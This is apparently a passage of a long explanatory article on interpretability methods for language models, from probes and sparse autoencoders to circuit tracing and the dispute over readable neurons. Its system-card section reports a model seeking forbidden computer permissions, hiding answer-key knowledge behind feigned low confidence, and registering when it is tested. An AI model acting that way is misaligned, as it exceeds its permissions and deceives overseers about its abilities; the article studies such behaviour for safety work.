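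Probing had its heyday between 2016 and 2019, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026). Researchers found many kinds of information in activations, but Barez, Wu and colleagues caution them to think carefully about what they can conclude from its presence alone. For example, a probe may succeed because it learned the labels itself. To check this, researchers can give the words random labels and train the probe again. If it learns the random labels as well as the real ones, its success is little evidence about the model.

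A probe also depends on the texts used to build it. If all the harmful examples are rude and all the harmless ones are polite, the probe may detect rudeness instead of harmfulness. Similarly, researchers who average the model's activations over texts about pet cats may miss how it represents cats in a biology paper. Such mistakes matter more for concepts such as dishonesty, because it is hard to list in advance all the contexts where they appear.

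### Activation patching

To find out whether a model uses some piece of information, researchers have to change it and see what happens to the output. They can do this by activation patching, which needs two prompts that differ in one respect. Take "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "The Colosseum is in the city of". The method has three steps:

1. Run the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt (the clean run) and store its activations.
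2. Run it on the Colosseum prompt (the corrupted run).
3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but at one layer and one word overwrite the activations with those from the clean run, then let the calculation continue.

Before a model computes probabilities, it gives each token a raw score, called a logit. A convenient measure of the behaviour is the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome". The numbers in this table are invented.

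| Run | "Paris" score minus "Rome" score | Odds of "Paris" against "Rome" |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4.0 | 55 to 1 |
| Corrupted | −1.0 | 1 to 2.7 |
| Patched | 2.5 | 12 to 1 |

The share of the behaviour that the patch restored is

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2.5 − (−1.0)) / (4.0 − (−1.0)) = 3.5 / 5.0 = 0.7

A share of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it restored the whole difference. Researchers repeat the third step at every layer and word to map where the difference between the two prompts affects the answer.

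In this example, researchers could say that the patched activations carry information that causes 70 per cent of the difference between these two prompts on this measure. The result depends on both the measure and the prompts. If they measured the probability of "Paris" when the only choices are "Paris" and "Rome", the three runs would give 0.98, 0.27 and 0.92, and the same patch would restore 92 per cent. A different pair of prompts, such as one that asks about rivers, might give a different map altogether.

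The shares also need not add up to 1. Suppose either of two parts of a model is enough to produce the answer. Patching either one alone restores everything, so the shares add up to 2. Ablating (switching off) either one alone changes nothing, so someone who tested them one at a time might conclude that neither matters. This happens in real models. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads, the units that make up attention layers. A few of these heads contributed little until the researchers switched off others, and then made up for much of the lost effect.

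### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Patching a whole layer shows where information is but not what it is. Patching one concept at a time would be more useful, but this is hard to do with single neurons because many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things that seem unrelated. Researchers also dispute how many neurons have a readable meaning at all. According to the superposition hypothesis, neurons are polysemantic because a model stores more features than it has neurons. A feature is a pattern of activations that stands for something a person can name, and these patterns overlap.

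Suppose a model has two activations to store three features. It can give each feature a direction at 120 degrees to the others: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). When only the second feature is active, the activations are (−0.5, 0.87). To read a feature, the next layer multiplies each activation by the matching number in that feature's direction and adds the results. The three readings are −0.5, 1 and −0.5, and if the layer replaces negative numbers with zero, only the second feature is left. But when all three features are active, the activations add up to (0, 0), and the next layer can't detect any of them.

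A large model has room for far more directions. If two directions are exactly perpendicular, activity along one does not affect the reading of the other, but a space of 10,000 dimensions can hold only 10,000 mutually perpendicular directions. It can hold vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. Two random directions in this space typically have a cosine of about 0.01, which puts them about half a degree from a right angle. If the model can still work with cosines up to ε, a standard estimate is that about exp(dε²/4) directions fit in d dimensions. For d = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, this is e²⁵, or about 70 billion, all within six degrees of perpendicular to one another.

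Superposition makes features interfere with one another. With 20 random features active at strength 1, the reading for an absent feature is off by about √20 × 0.01 ≈ 0.04, which is easy to tell from 1. With 5,000 active, the error grows to about 0.7, and the reading is nearly useless. Superposition therefore works only if few features are active at a time. This is plausible for language, because any one sentence concerns very few of the things a model has learned about.

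A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the overlap. It is a second, smaller network that takes in the activations h from one layer of the model and has two parts. The encoder turns h into a much longer list of feature strengths, f, and the decoder tries to rebuild the activations from that list:

f = max(0, W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂f + b₂

Here W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, b₁ and b₂ are lists of constants, and ĥ is the reconstruction. Each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts all of these numbers to lower

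loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between h and ĥ. The second is a sparsity penalty, the sum of the feature strengths multiplied by a constant λ that the researchers choose.

The example with three features shows why the penalty is necessary. The strengths (0, 1, 0) reproduce the activations (−0.5, 0.87) exactly, but so do (1, 2, 1), because the three directions cancel when added in equal amounts. Reconstruction error alone therefore cannot distinguish the two lists. The penalty is λ for the first list and 4λ for the second, so training favours the list with only one active feature. If researchers set λ too high, though, the autoencoder will drop weak features and reconstruct the activations less accurately.

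The output is a list of numbered features without names. To name one, a person or another model looks at the texts on which it is most active and guesses what they have in common. Researchers can then say that a few features approximately add up to the model's activations, and that a feature tends to be active on a certain kind of text. This doesn't establish whether the model computes with that feature, which they can test by changing the feature's strength and observing the model's output.

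The first results, in 2023, caused great excitement. In a model with only 512 neurons, researchers found a feature that seemed to stand for God. Astral Codex Ten reports that such features turned out to be much vaguer than their labels suggested when people later watched them more closely. A "God" feature might be active on any faintly religious or awe-inspiring text, or on text with no apparent connection to God. Different teams analysing the same model also found different features. Barez and colleagues list this inconsistency among the method's known failures, along with features that are never active and features that duplicate each other.

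### What Google DeepMind found

A list of features is hard to judge by looking at it, so Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested sparse autoencoders on a task that a probe could also do, detecting harmful intent in users' requests to one of Google's open models. The team had hoped that detectors built from the autoencoder's features would work better than ordinary probes on unfamiliar requests, such as jailbreaks. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported the outcome in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (March 2025).

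Ordinary linear probes separated harmful from harmless requests nearly perfectly, even when the requests were unfamiliar. No single feature from the autoencoder could separate them even in the training examples. A combination of about twenty features could, but it did distinctly worse than the probes on unfamiliar requests. A probe fitted to the autoencoder's reconstruction ĥ, instead of the original activations h, also did worse on unfamiliar requests, so the autoencoder had evidently discarded some of the relevant information. Its loss measures the size of an error, and a small error can still matter a great deal for a particular task.

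The comparison favours probes in one respect, because researchers train them on labelled examples of what they want to find. An autoencoder needs no labels, so it might reveal a feature that nobody had thought to look for. The result provides little evidence about that exploratory use, but it is strong evidence against using these autoencoders as detectors when labelled examples are available, as they are at most companies that want to filter harmful requests.

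DeepMind's team responded by lowering the priority of research on sparse autoencoders, though it kept them as a tool for exploration. In December 2025 it went further and argued for what it called pragmatic interpretability. Researchers using this approach choose a safety problem, find a task on which they can measure progress, and use the simplest method that works, even if it leaves most of the model unexplained. Barez and colleagues count this as one of six research orientations. Another, which they call ambitious interpretability, still has the goal of explaining a model's mechanisms completely.

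### Circuit tracing

A probe or an autoencoder shows what a layer contains, but not how one step leads to the next. To find that out, researchers look for circuits, sets of connected parts that carry out a nameable computation. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) probably contains the largest published collection of circuits from a commercial chatbot model. It studies Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight model for customers, using a method that its companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, explains in detail.

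The researchers first train a replacement model. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, except that it learns to reproduce what the model's layers of neurons compute from their inputs, using features in place of neurons. The one for Haiku had 30 million features. For each prompt, they then:

1. run the original model and the replacement, and record the gaps between them as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret
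2. keep the original model's attention patterns (which words it draws information from) as they are, without explaining them
3. calculate how much each feature contributed to the others and to the output, and discard the weak contributions
4. group features with related meanings by hand, which gives a diagram of the steps from prompt to answer
5. test the diagram by suppressing or swapping features in the original model.

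Haiku completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The diagram showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. To test whether the model had instead memorised that Dallas goes with Austin, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". A direct connection from Dallas to Austin operated alongside this two-step route.

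In their better-known addition example, Haiku computes 36 + 59 by two routes at once. One route adds the numbers roughly and gets a sum near 92. The other uses features that work like a memorised table to get the sum's last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. The only number within five of 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the model's answer.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The diagram for this longer conversation contained the same two routes as before and no sign of carrying. The reply was right that 6 and 9 determine the last digit, but it left out the rough sum and added a step that the researchers could not find. Lindsey and colleagues attribute this mismatch to training. A model learns to produce explanations like those people write, and it separately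 learns a way to get the right answer, but nothing in training makes its explanation match the method it uses.

The feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 was also active in text that was not an arithmetic problem. In a list of scientific references, one entry cited volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. A reader can work out the year by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began, and the model did something similar to predict 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This result supports the claim that the feature takes part in addition, because an explanation that fitted only the original prompt probably would not have predicted the change.

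Another case concerns why chatbots invent facts. Asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku replied that it could find no record of him. The researchers found "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default in any conversation with a user. Features for well-known names, such as Michael Jordan's, switch them off. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, the model named a sport more or less at random, in one case chess. This suggests that the model may invent an answer when a name is familiar enough to switch off the default but the model has too little information about the person. But the researchers had to change the features far more than they naturally vary. Activating the features for unknown names also failed to make the model decline the question about Jordan, so the circuit they found is only part of the mechanism.

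Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is their own judgement of a method they developed, not a score on a fixed set of prompts. The examples they published are successes, and even in those they say they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms. One of the biggest gaps was that the method did not explain attention patterns. When they traced how the model finds the opposite of "small" in French, one crucial interaction ran through attention and did not appear in the diagram. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) later added a way to trace such patterns, which they called a major missing piece.

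A diagram alone shows how the replacement model may have produced one output. If researchers suppress or swap the features and the original model's answer changes as the diagram predicts, they can say that those features helped cause the answer to that prompt. They can then answer some "what if" questions, such as what the model would have answered if it had represented California. They cannot say that the model adds all numbers this way, or that nothing else contributed to the answer.

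### Turning activations into words

Reading these diagrams takes a lot of skill and time. Several newer methods turn activations directly into words. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic described one of these methods in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

At each token, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to. After the last layer, a fixed table of weights turns the list into a score for each possible next token. An older method, the logit lens, applies this table to the list at an earlier layer to show what the model would predict if it stopped there. It works fairly well near the last layer but often gives gibberish earlier on, because earlier layers represent information in a different format.

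Gurnee and colleagues correct for the difference in format. For each layer, they calculate how a small change in each number would alter the numbers at the last layer, both at the same word and at later ones. They average the results over 1,000 prompts. This gives a table J, which they use to translate an activation h into scores for tokens:

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(Jh))

Here "norm" rescales the numbers and "softmax" turns scores into probabilities. A table of such rates of change is called a Jacobian, so the method is called the Jacobian lens. It produces a ranked list of the words that the activation tends to make the model output, now or later. Averaging keeps connections that hold in only one context from distorting the list. Astral Codex Ten points out that "enemy" makes "France" more likely in a British account of the Napoleonic Wars, but not in most other texts.

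In one experiment, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying out a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the top words in the lens changed from "arithmetic" to "nine" to "seven" across successive layers. None of these words appeared in the model's output.

They also tested whether the words the lens finds affect what the model reports. They asked it to think of a sport and then name it, and just before the answer the lens gave "Soccer". When they swapped the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". In a larger test with fourteen categories, swapping lens directions put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 88 per cent of trials. They then split the model's full representation of each item into the part the lens captures and the part it misses. The captured part made up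 only 6 to 7 per cent of the representation, measured by variance, but swapping it still succeeded in 59 per cent of trials. Swapping the rest succeeded in 5 per cent, even though the researchers made the two changes equally large.

The lens therefore seems to pick out a small part of the activations that matters a great deal for what the model can report. That part never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variance in the activations. The lens is much less informative about everything else. It covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the model.

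Another experiment shows why an auditor should not infer too much from a word's absence from the lens's top words. The researchers gave the model a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When they asked for the next word, the model supplied an adjective, but "adjective" was not among the lens's top words. When they asked which part of speech would come next, "adjective" did appear, although the model had used the information both times. Most of these results come from Anthropic's staff studying the company's own models, though *J-Space*, an article on Hugging Face's site, reproduces a small example on an open model.

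Activation verbalizers describe a model's activations in whole sentences instead of single words. To build one, researchers train a language model to take in another model's activations and answer questions about them, such as what text that model is processing or what its hidden instructions are. A natural language autoencoder adds a way to check the description, using one network to turn the activations into text and a second to rebuild them from the text alone. If the rebuilt activations are close to the originals, the description must carry much of the information in them, though this does not prove that every sentence in it is true.

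These descriptions are much easier to read than a list of features, but Astral Codex Ten points out that the interpreter is itself a language model that nobody fully understands. It may guess when it does not know, as chatbots do, and it may miss kinds of misconduct that its training did not include. People who use it to study another model therefore also need to check the interpreter.

### System cards and live products

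Developers have begun to use these methods when they test a model before release, and they report the results in documents called system cards. Astral Codex Ten goes through several examples from the card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview (2026). One concerns evaluation awareness, which is whether a model registers that it is being tested. A model that does may behave better than it would in real use, which would make the test results too reassuring.

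Anthropic built a probe for evaluation awareness, which detected it in Mythos between 8 and 17 per cent of the time during the tests. The researchers then suppressed the associated activations and repeated the tests. The model became modestly more likely to comply with harmful instructions and misuse, but deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. This is mildly reassuring about the original results, but no one knows how much of the model's awareness the suppression removed. The small change in behaviour could mean that awareness matters little or that most of it remained. Anthropic also made its tests harder to recognise as tests, which does not depend on the probe.

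In a second example, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder to study occasions when Mythos had tried to gain computer permissions it was not supposed to have. Features labelled as representing security risks and unsafe code were active on these occasions, and blocking them made the model more aggressive. The features had probably been helping to restrain it, since a model that no longer represents an action as risky has less reason to avoid it. If Anthropic had relied on the labels and blocked these features in the product, it would have made the model less safe.

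In a third case, Mythos came across an answer key during a test. An activation verbalizer described it as planning to give the right answer with low confidence, because high confidence would "look suspicious". Mythos did answer this way, which is some evidence that the description was accurate, although the verbalizer might have produced the same description from information about the answer key alone.

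In all three cases, internal evidence helped Anthropic decide how far to trust its behavioural tests, or work out what had caused something it had already seen. Astral Codex Ten mentions no case in which such evidence alone settled whether to release the model. The evidence therefore contributed to the decision indirectly, but it was still useful, because a company that relies on tests when releasing a model needs to know whether the model behaved differently because it was being tested.

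Live products mostly use the oldest and simplest method, the probe. Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* (January 2026) reports that the company has deployed probes against misuse in public versions of Gemini. One reason is that probes need little computation. A model with 100 billion parameters performs roughly 100 billion multiplications for each token, while a probe on 10,000 activations adds 10,000, or one ten-millionth as many. Having a second language model read every conversation would take far more computation.

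DeepMind's team found that probes trained on short texts often failed on long ones. This can happen when a probe averages its scores over all tokens, because fifty suspicious tokens in a document of 50,000 carry only a thousandth of the weight. Probes that rely on the highest scores handled long texts better, but they also needed varied training examples to cope with other changes, such as conversations with many turns.

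Even an accurate probe produces many false alarms when misuse is rare. Suppose 100 out of 10 million conversations are harmful, and a probe catches 90 of them while wrongly flagging one harmless conversation in a thousand. It will flag about 10,000 harmless conversations, so fewer than one in a hundred alarms will be genuine. A company could not reasonably block all of these users, but it can pass the flagged conversations to a slower, more accurate classifier, which then has to read only about a thousandth of the traffic. DeepMind's team found that combining probes with a language model as a second judge gave the best accuracy while using little compute.

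Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026) describes a similar system. Classifiers that need little compute screen all traffic and forward suspicious exchanges, and probes on the model's activations work alongside separate classifiers. The system refused 0.05 per cent of production requests. Anthropic also introduced six probes to track different kinds of cybersecurity misuse when it released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

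Astral Codex Ten explains why penalising a model during training whenever a probe detects an unwanted concept can backfire. If the concept helps the model earn rewards elsewhere in its training, the training algorithm may find weights that represent it in a different direction. The penalty would then disappear while the behaviour remained, and the company would have lost a working detector.

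## Whether single neurons have readable meanings

Sparse autoencoders became popular because researchers had largely given up on reading single neurons. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who had helped persuade them to give up, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that they had done so too early. He claims that most neurons in today's language models have one main function that a person can name, so researchers can study a model directly without first training a second network to interpret it. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, and calls his essay a working hypothesis. If he is right, some of the opacity that researchers attributed to the models came from their own tools.

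### The cat and car neuron

The best-known polysemantic neuron is in InceptionV1, an image-recognition model that Google built in 2014. In *Zoom In* (2020), Cammarata, Chris Olah and others reported that this neuron fired (activated strongly) for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) cites two more examples from ResNet50, another image model. One neuron fired for lipstick and wild boars, and the other fired for clock faces, combination locks and tall birds that walk on the ground.

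Cammarata now says that the cat and car neuron detects V shapes, which appear in a cat's pointed face and the front of a car seen at an angle. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, pool-table corners and the noses of bullet trains also activate it, and round shapes inhibit it. Cammarata had studied the model for thousands of hours, but says he needed only about five seconds to see the pattern once he looked for one. He revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V is what they share.

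"Cats and car fronts" and "V shapes" fit the original pictures equally well, but "V shapes" does better on pictures of other things because it also covers the pool table and the train. Testing an explanation on new pictures is important because people can find a link between almost any two things afterwards. Clock faces and combination locks, for example, are both round dials with marks around the edge, though it is hard to see how birds fit that description. Anyone who thinks the neuron that responds to all three also has a single meaning should be able to predict what other object will make it fire.

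A correct description of what makes a neuron fire does not explain how the rest of the network uses its output. If a neuron fires for a V shape, later layers might treat that as evidence for a cat, a car or a pool table, depending on what else is in the picture. Researchers who say that a neuron has one meaning may therefore be referring to its inputs or its effects, and a neuron can have a single meaning in one of these senses but not the other.

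### What Cammarata counted

For language models, Cammarata's main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. He estimates that about 90 per cent of its neuron poles have one main job and 7 per cent have two related jobs. He does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent.

A simple neuron outputs either zero or a positive number, but in Qwen3 and most other recent language models, a neuron multiplies two numbers. One of them, the gate, is positive or close to zero, while the other can have either sign. If the gate is 3 and the other number is −2, their product, the activation, is −6. The neuron multiplies the activation by a fixed list of numbers, w, and adds the result to the list that every layer reads. An activation of −6 therefore subtracts 6w where +6 would add it, and this may have quite a different meaning for the later layers. Each of the two signs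 is called a pole.

The 90 per cent figure therefore applies to poles, not neurons. If a neuron's two poles were independent, both would have one main job in only 81 per cent of neurons (0.9 × 0.9), and those two jobs might still differ.

Many of the poles Cammarata counts as having one main job also respond to other things. He attributes most of these extra responses to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron acquires new uses during training that are related to its earlier ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it mixed two unrelated things. Superposition, by contrast, could mix features that really are unrelated, because a model with too few neurons can combine any features that rarely occur together.

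If a neuron's uses grew out of one another, knowing one helps researchers find the others. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes a case from the essay where this worked. A neuron in a frontier language model fired mostly on "pr", but also on some Bengali text and on web addresses containing Base64, a code that turns data into strings of letters and digits. Cammarata thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture. When he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" there too.

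Cammarata says the percentages depend on how many of the weaker activations he counts. One neuron fires strongly for the Titanic and weakly for other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. If he counts only strong activations, about 97 per cent of the neurons in the small sets he has examined closely are not arbitrary mixtures. He warns against taking any single score too seriously, and says he included one because early reviewers wanted a rough number.

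He has stronger evidence about image models, where he could change the architecture and observe the effect. When he and his colleagues first studied InceptionV1, they found almost no readable neurons in its last layer. He has now trained versions with later architectural improvements but the same size and training data, and reports that 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. Neurons in the smaller versions did not mix unrelated things either, but they were broader, such as one for cars in general where a larger version had several for particular kinds of car. This is good evidence that the unreadable neurons in InceptionV1's last layer resulted from its architecture and not from a shortage of neurons. It is weaker evidence about language models, which have a different architecture and task.

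### From 1.7 per cent to 70 per cent

In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable. That figure comes from GPT-2 XL, an older and smaller language model with 307,200 neurons. As thezvi points out, it is not directly comparable with the new 90 per cent, though many readers compared the two. Cammarata has since re-examined GPT-2 XL with current AI tools. He estimates that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. Chance in sampling could shift that result by about four percentage points either way, far less than the rise from 1.7 per cent.

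In 2023, OpenAI ran a different test on the same model. It had GPT-4 write a short explanation of each neuron, then measured how well the explanation predicted the neuron's activations. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that the explanation captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7 per cent of the total.

A neuron can fail such a test and still respond mainly to one thing. Suppose a neuron's activation jumps by 10 on one token in a thousand, always in text about the Titanic, and otherwise fluctuates with a standard deviation of 0.5. The jumps contribute about 0.001 × 10² = 0.1 to the variance, and the fluctuations contribute 0.5² = 0.25. An explanation that predicts every jump but none of the fluctuations captures 0.1 / 0.35, or 29 per cent, of the variance and fails. Some of the rise from 1.7 to 70 per cent must come from better tools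 and some from a more lenient test. Someone could separate the two by repeating the 2023 test with a current model writing the explanations.

Other measures give other results again.

| Network | What counted as readable | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Standard language model at Anthropic | A person could quickly find a clear hypothesis | 35% of neurons |
| The same with a changed architecture | The same | 60% of neurons |
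| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | GPT-4's explanation captured over half the variance | 1.7% of neurons |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | One main meaning | about 70% of 500 neurons |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | One main job | about 90% of poles |

The two Anthropic figures come from an earlier experiment with a new kind of neuron, summarised in *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*. The experiment supports Cammarata's view that architecture affects how readable neurons are. But the new neurons may also have hidden other features, making them even harder to read. A high share of readable neurons does not by itself show that those neurons account for everything the network computes.

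### What Goodfire measured

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is a technical companion to the essay, published by Goodfire on 10 November 2026. Cammarata is one of its five authors. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, the neurons in a layer are divided into many groups, called experts, and a small router picks a few experts for each token.

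The team first tested how many activations the model needs at a time. For each token, they kept the strongest 7.8 per cent of the activations in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. This raised the model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, by 2.9 per cent. For example, a loss of 2.0 would rise to 2.058, and the typical probability the model gave to the right token would fall from 13.5 to 12.8 per cent.

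This change is small, which supports Cammarata's decision to judge neurons mainly by their strong activations. But because it is an average, the test could miss rare but important uses of weak activations. If the whole increase came from one token in a hundred, the loss on those tokens would rise by 5.8, and the model would give the right token a probability about 330 times lower.

The team then had AI agents run experiments on individual neurons and write short descriptions of them. To test a description, the team gave it to a judge model and asked whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. The judge was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text, but a vague description can pass this test. One of the paper's examples is a neuron for Colorado that occasionally serves a second purpose connected with tornadoes. A judge told only that the neuron had something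 to do with American places would probably tell most passages about Colorado from random ones, and leaving tornadoes out of the description would barely lower its score.

A harder test was to replace the neuron with its description. Silencing a neuron somewhat damages the model's predictions. The team had the judge guess the neuron's activation at each token from the description alone, replaced the real activations with these guesses, and measured how much of the damage this repaired. In the range where the neuron fires strongly, it repaired 73 per cent of the damage that could be repaired, which may be less than the total damage. If only 80 per cent of the total could be repaired, for instance, the descriptions would have repaired 58 per cent of the total.

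The judge could also use the descriptions to write new text that made neurons fire more strongly than any text in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which would be very hard if the descriptions were merely plausible. Together, the tests show that short descriptions capture much of what these neurons do when they fire strongly. But Tigges and colleagues say that some neurons are polysemantic.

### What a neuron adds to the output

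On 23 November, Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, published two posts that examine neurons by their effects as well as their inputs. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. The neuron adds "John" to the output both when the question is about the author of the fourth Gospel and when it is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. Anyone who looked only at its inputs would probably call the neuron polysemantic, but it has the same effect in both cases. An automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention John.

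Shone and Dunlap read each neuron's contribution with the Jacobian lens, which translates activations into words. They tested these readings by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' outputs to other layers. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or less of the cases they sampled. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, so researchers may not need a separate dictionary for each layer.

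Individual facts were spread across more neurons. The researchers usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, though most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact. People can therefore learn how a model recalls a fact by reading the neurons involved, but they have to read many of them.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tried using neurons for safety work on open models. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons without labelled examples. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Google DeepMind had found the same weakness in sparse autoencoders.

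Neurons did better at other tasks. They could steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods, and they helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had planted in models. They also helped show that most of the methods tested for making a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge seem to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Results like these require only that enough neurons are readable for the purpose, not that every neuron has exactly one meaning.

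### Is the neuron the right unit?

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose. Several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. He does not think the work significantly changes the big picture.

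The history of the "diy" neuron explains why it fires for both "iy" and "do it yourself", but a person who sees it fire still doesn't know which of them the model has come across. Cammarata would reply that why the uses share a neuron matters more than where one draws the line around "one thing". This is a reasonable answer if the aim is to find out whether networks mix concepts arbitrarily, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to tell from a neuron's firing what the model has come across.

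Tigges and colleagues partly avoid the problem by sorting a neuron's activity by the job it does in the network and treating similarity between the texts as secondary. This makes the definition more exact, but a neuron may then count as having one job even when the texts that activate it seem to have nothing in common, as with the two Johns.

There is also evidence that examining single neurons misses some features. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that sparse autoencoders found curve detectors in InceptionV1 that nobody could see by looking at single neurons. The autoencoders also split some polysemantic neurons into parts with clearer meanings. In AlexNet, another image model, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that explanations based on neurons were less complete and harder to understand than those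 based on principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. Cammarata could answer that both models have the kind of old architecture he blames for messy neurons. That answer is weaker for the curve detectors, because they are in InceptionV1's early layers and his complaint is mainly about the late ones.

For language models, the most useful independent support comes from Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They found that circuits built from neurons need no more parts than circuits built from the features of sparse autoencoders, and used this to trace circuits directly through neurons. The paper was peer-reviewed and presented at ICML, a major machine-learning conference, while no peer review has been reported for Goodfire's work or the Anthropic posts.

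None of this settles whether superposition exists in language models. Barez and colleagues say it is still a hypothesis and that polysemantic neurons do not prove it. Sparse autoencoders do not prove it either, because they can find readable features even where there is no superposition. Readable neurons do not disprove it, because each of a hundred neurons could have a clear main meaning while their weak activations jointly stored something else. A researcher who looked only at strong activations would miss it.

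### How many neurons one token takes

Five days after the Anthropic posts, the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai objected in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026) that Goodfire's figures on how few activations matter all come from one model. The post is new and unreviewed, and the group had not posted on the forum before. It measured how many neurons per token 23 open models needed to keep the rise in loss within Goodfire's 2.9 per cent. In every family of models that don't use mixture-of-experts, the largest model needed more neurons per token than the smallest.

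| Family | Parameters, smallest to largest | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The share of neurons needed fell as models grew, from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent in Gemma 3. But the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed still rose about twentyfold.

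The group did not try to read the neurons, so these results do not show that they are unreadable. Cammarata expects larger models to have more and narrower neurons, which is compatible with a rising count. The allowance also becomes stricter as models improve. For example, 2.9 per cent is 0.087 for a small model with a loss of 3.0, but only 0.058 for a large one with a loss of 2.0. This may explain some of the increase, but it is very unlikely to explain a factor of twenty.

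A more direct challenge to Goodfire's result is that the router may make neurons look more specialised than they are. Neurons in an expert receive only the tokens that the router sends it, so if it gets only computer code, they will all seem to specialise in code. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent specialisation in those models must therefore come from the sorting. The group has not run this check on the model Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself, so the result may not carry over. It plans to check the 90 per cent figure by labelling neurons, which would test Cammarata's claim more directly.

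A complete account of a single token would require reading 286,000 neuron descriptions. At five seconds each, that would take a person almost 400 hours, or ten working weeks. AI systems could do the reading, but people would then have to trust their summaries.

### From readable neurons to an understood model

Even if Cammarata is right and every neuron has a clear description, those descriptions could still leave out what the network does. In the ten-weight network that finds the smaller of two numbers, after the first step, neuron A holds x if x is positive, and neuron B holds −x if x is negative. Both descriptions are complete and correct, but a reader couldn't tell from either one that the network compares two numbers.

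Hindustan Times reports a similar worry from Nanda. He accepts that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does, but thinks it will be hard to guarantee that they understand all of it. In his deliberately absurd example, a neuron for pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks, and neither neuron's description would hint at this.

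Checking every combination is not practical. GPT-2 XL, with its 307,200 neurons, has

307,200 × 307,199 / 2 ≈ 47 billion

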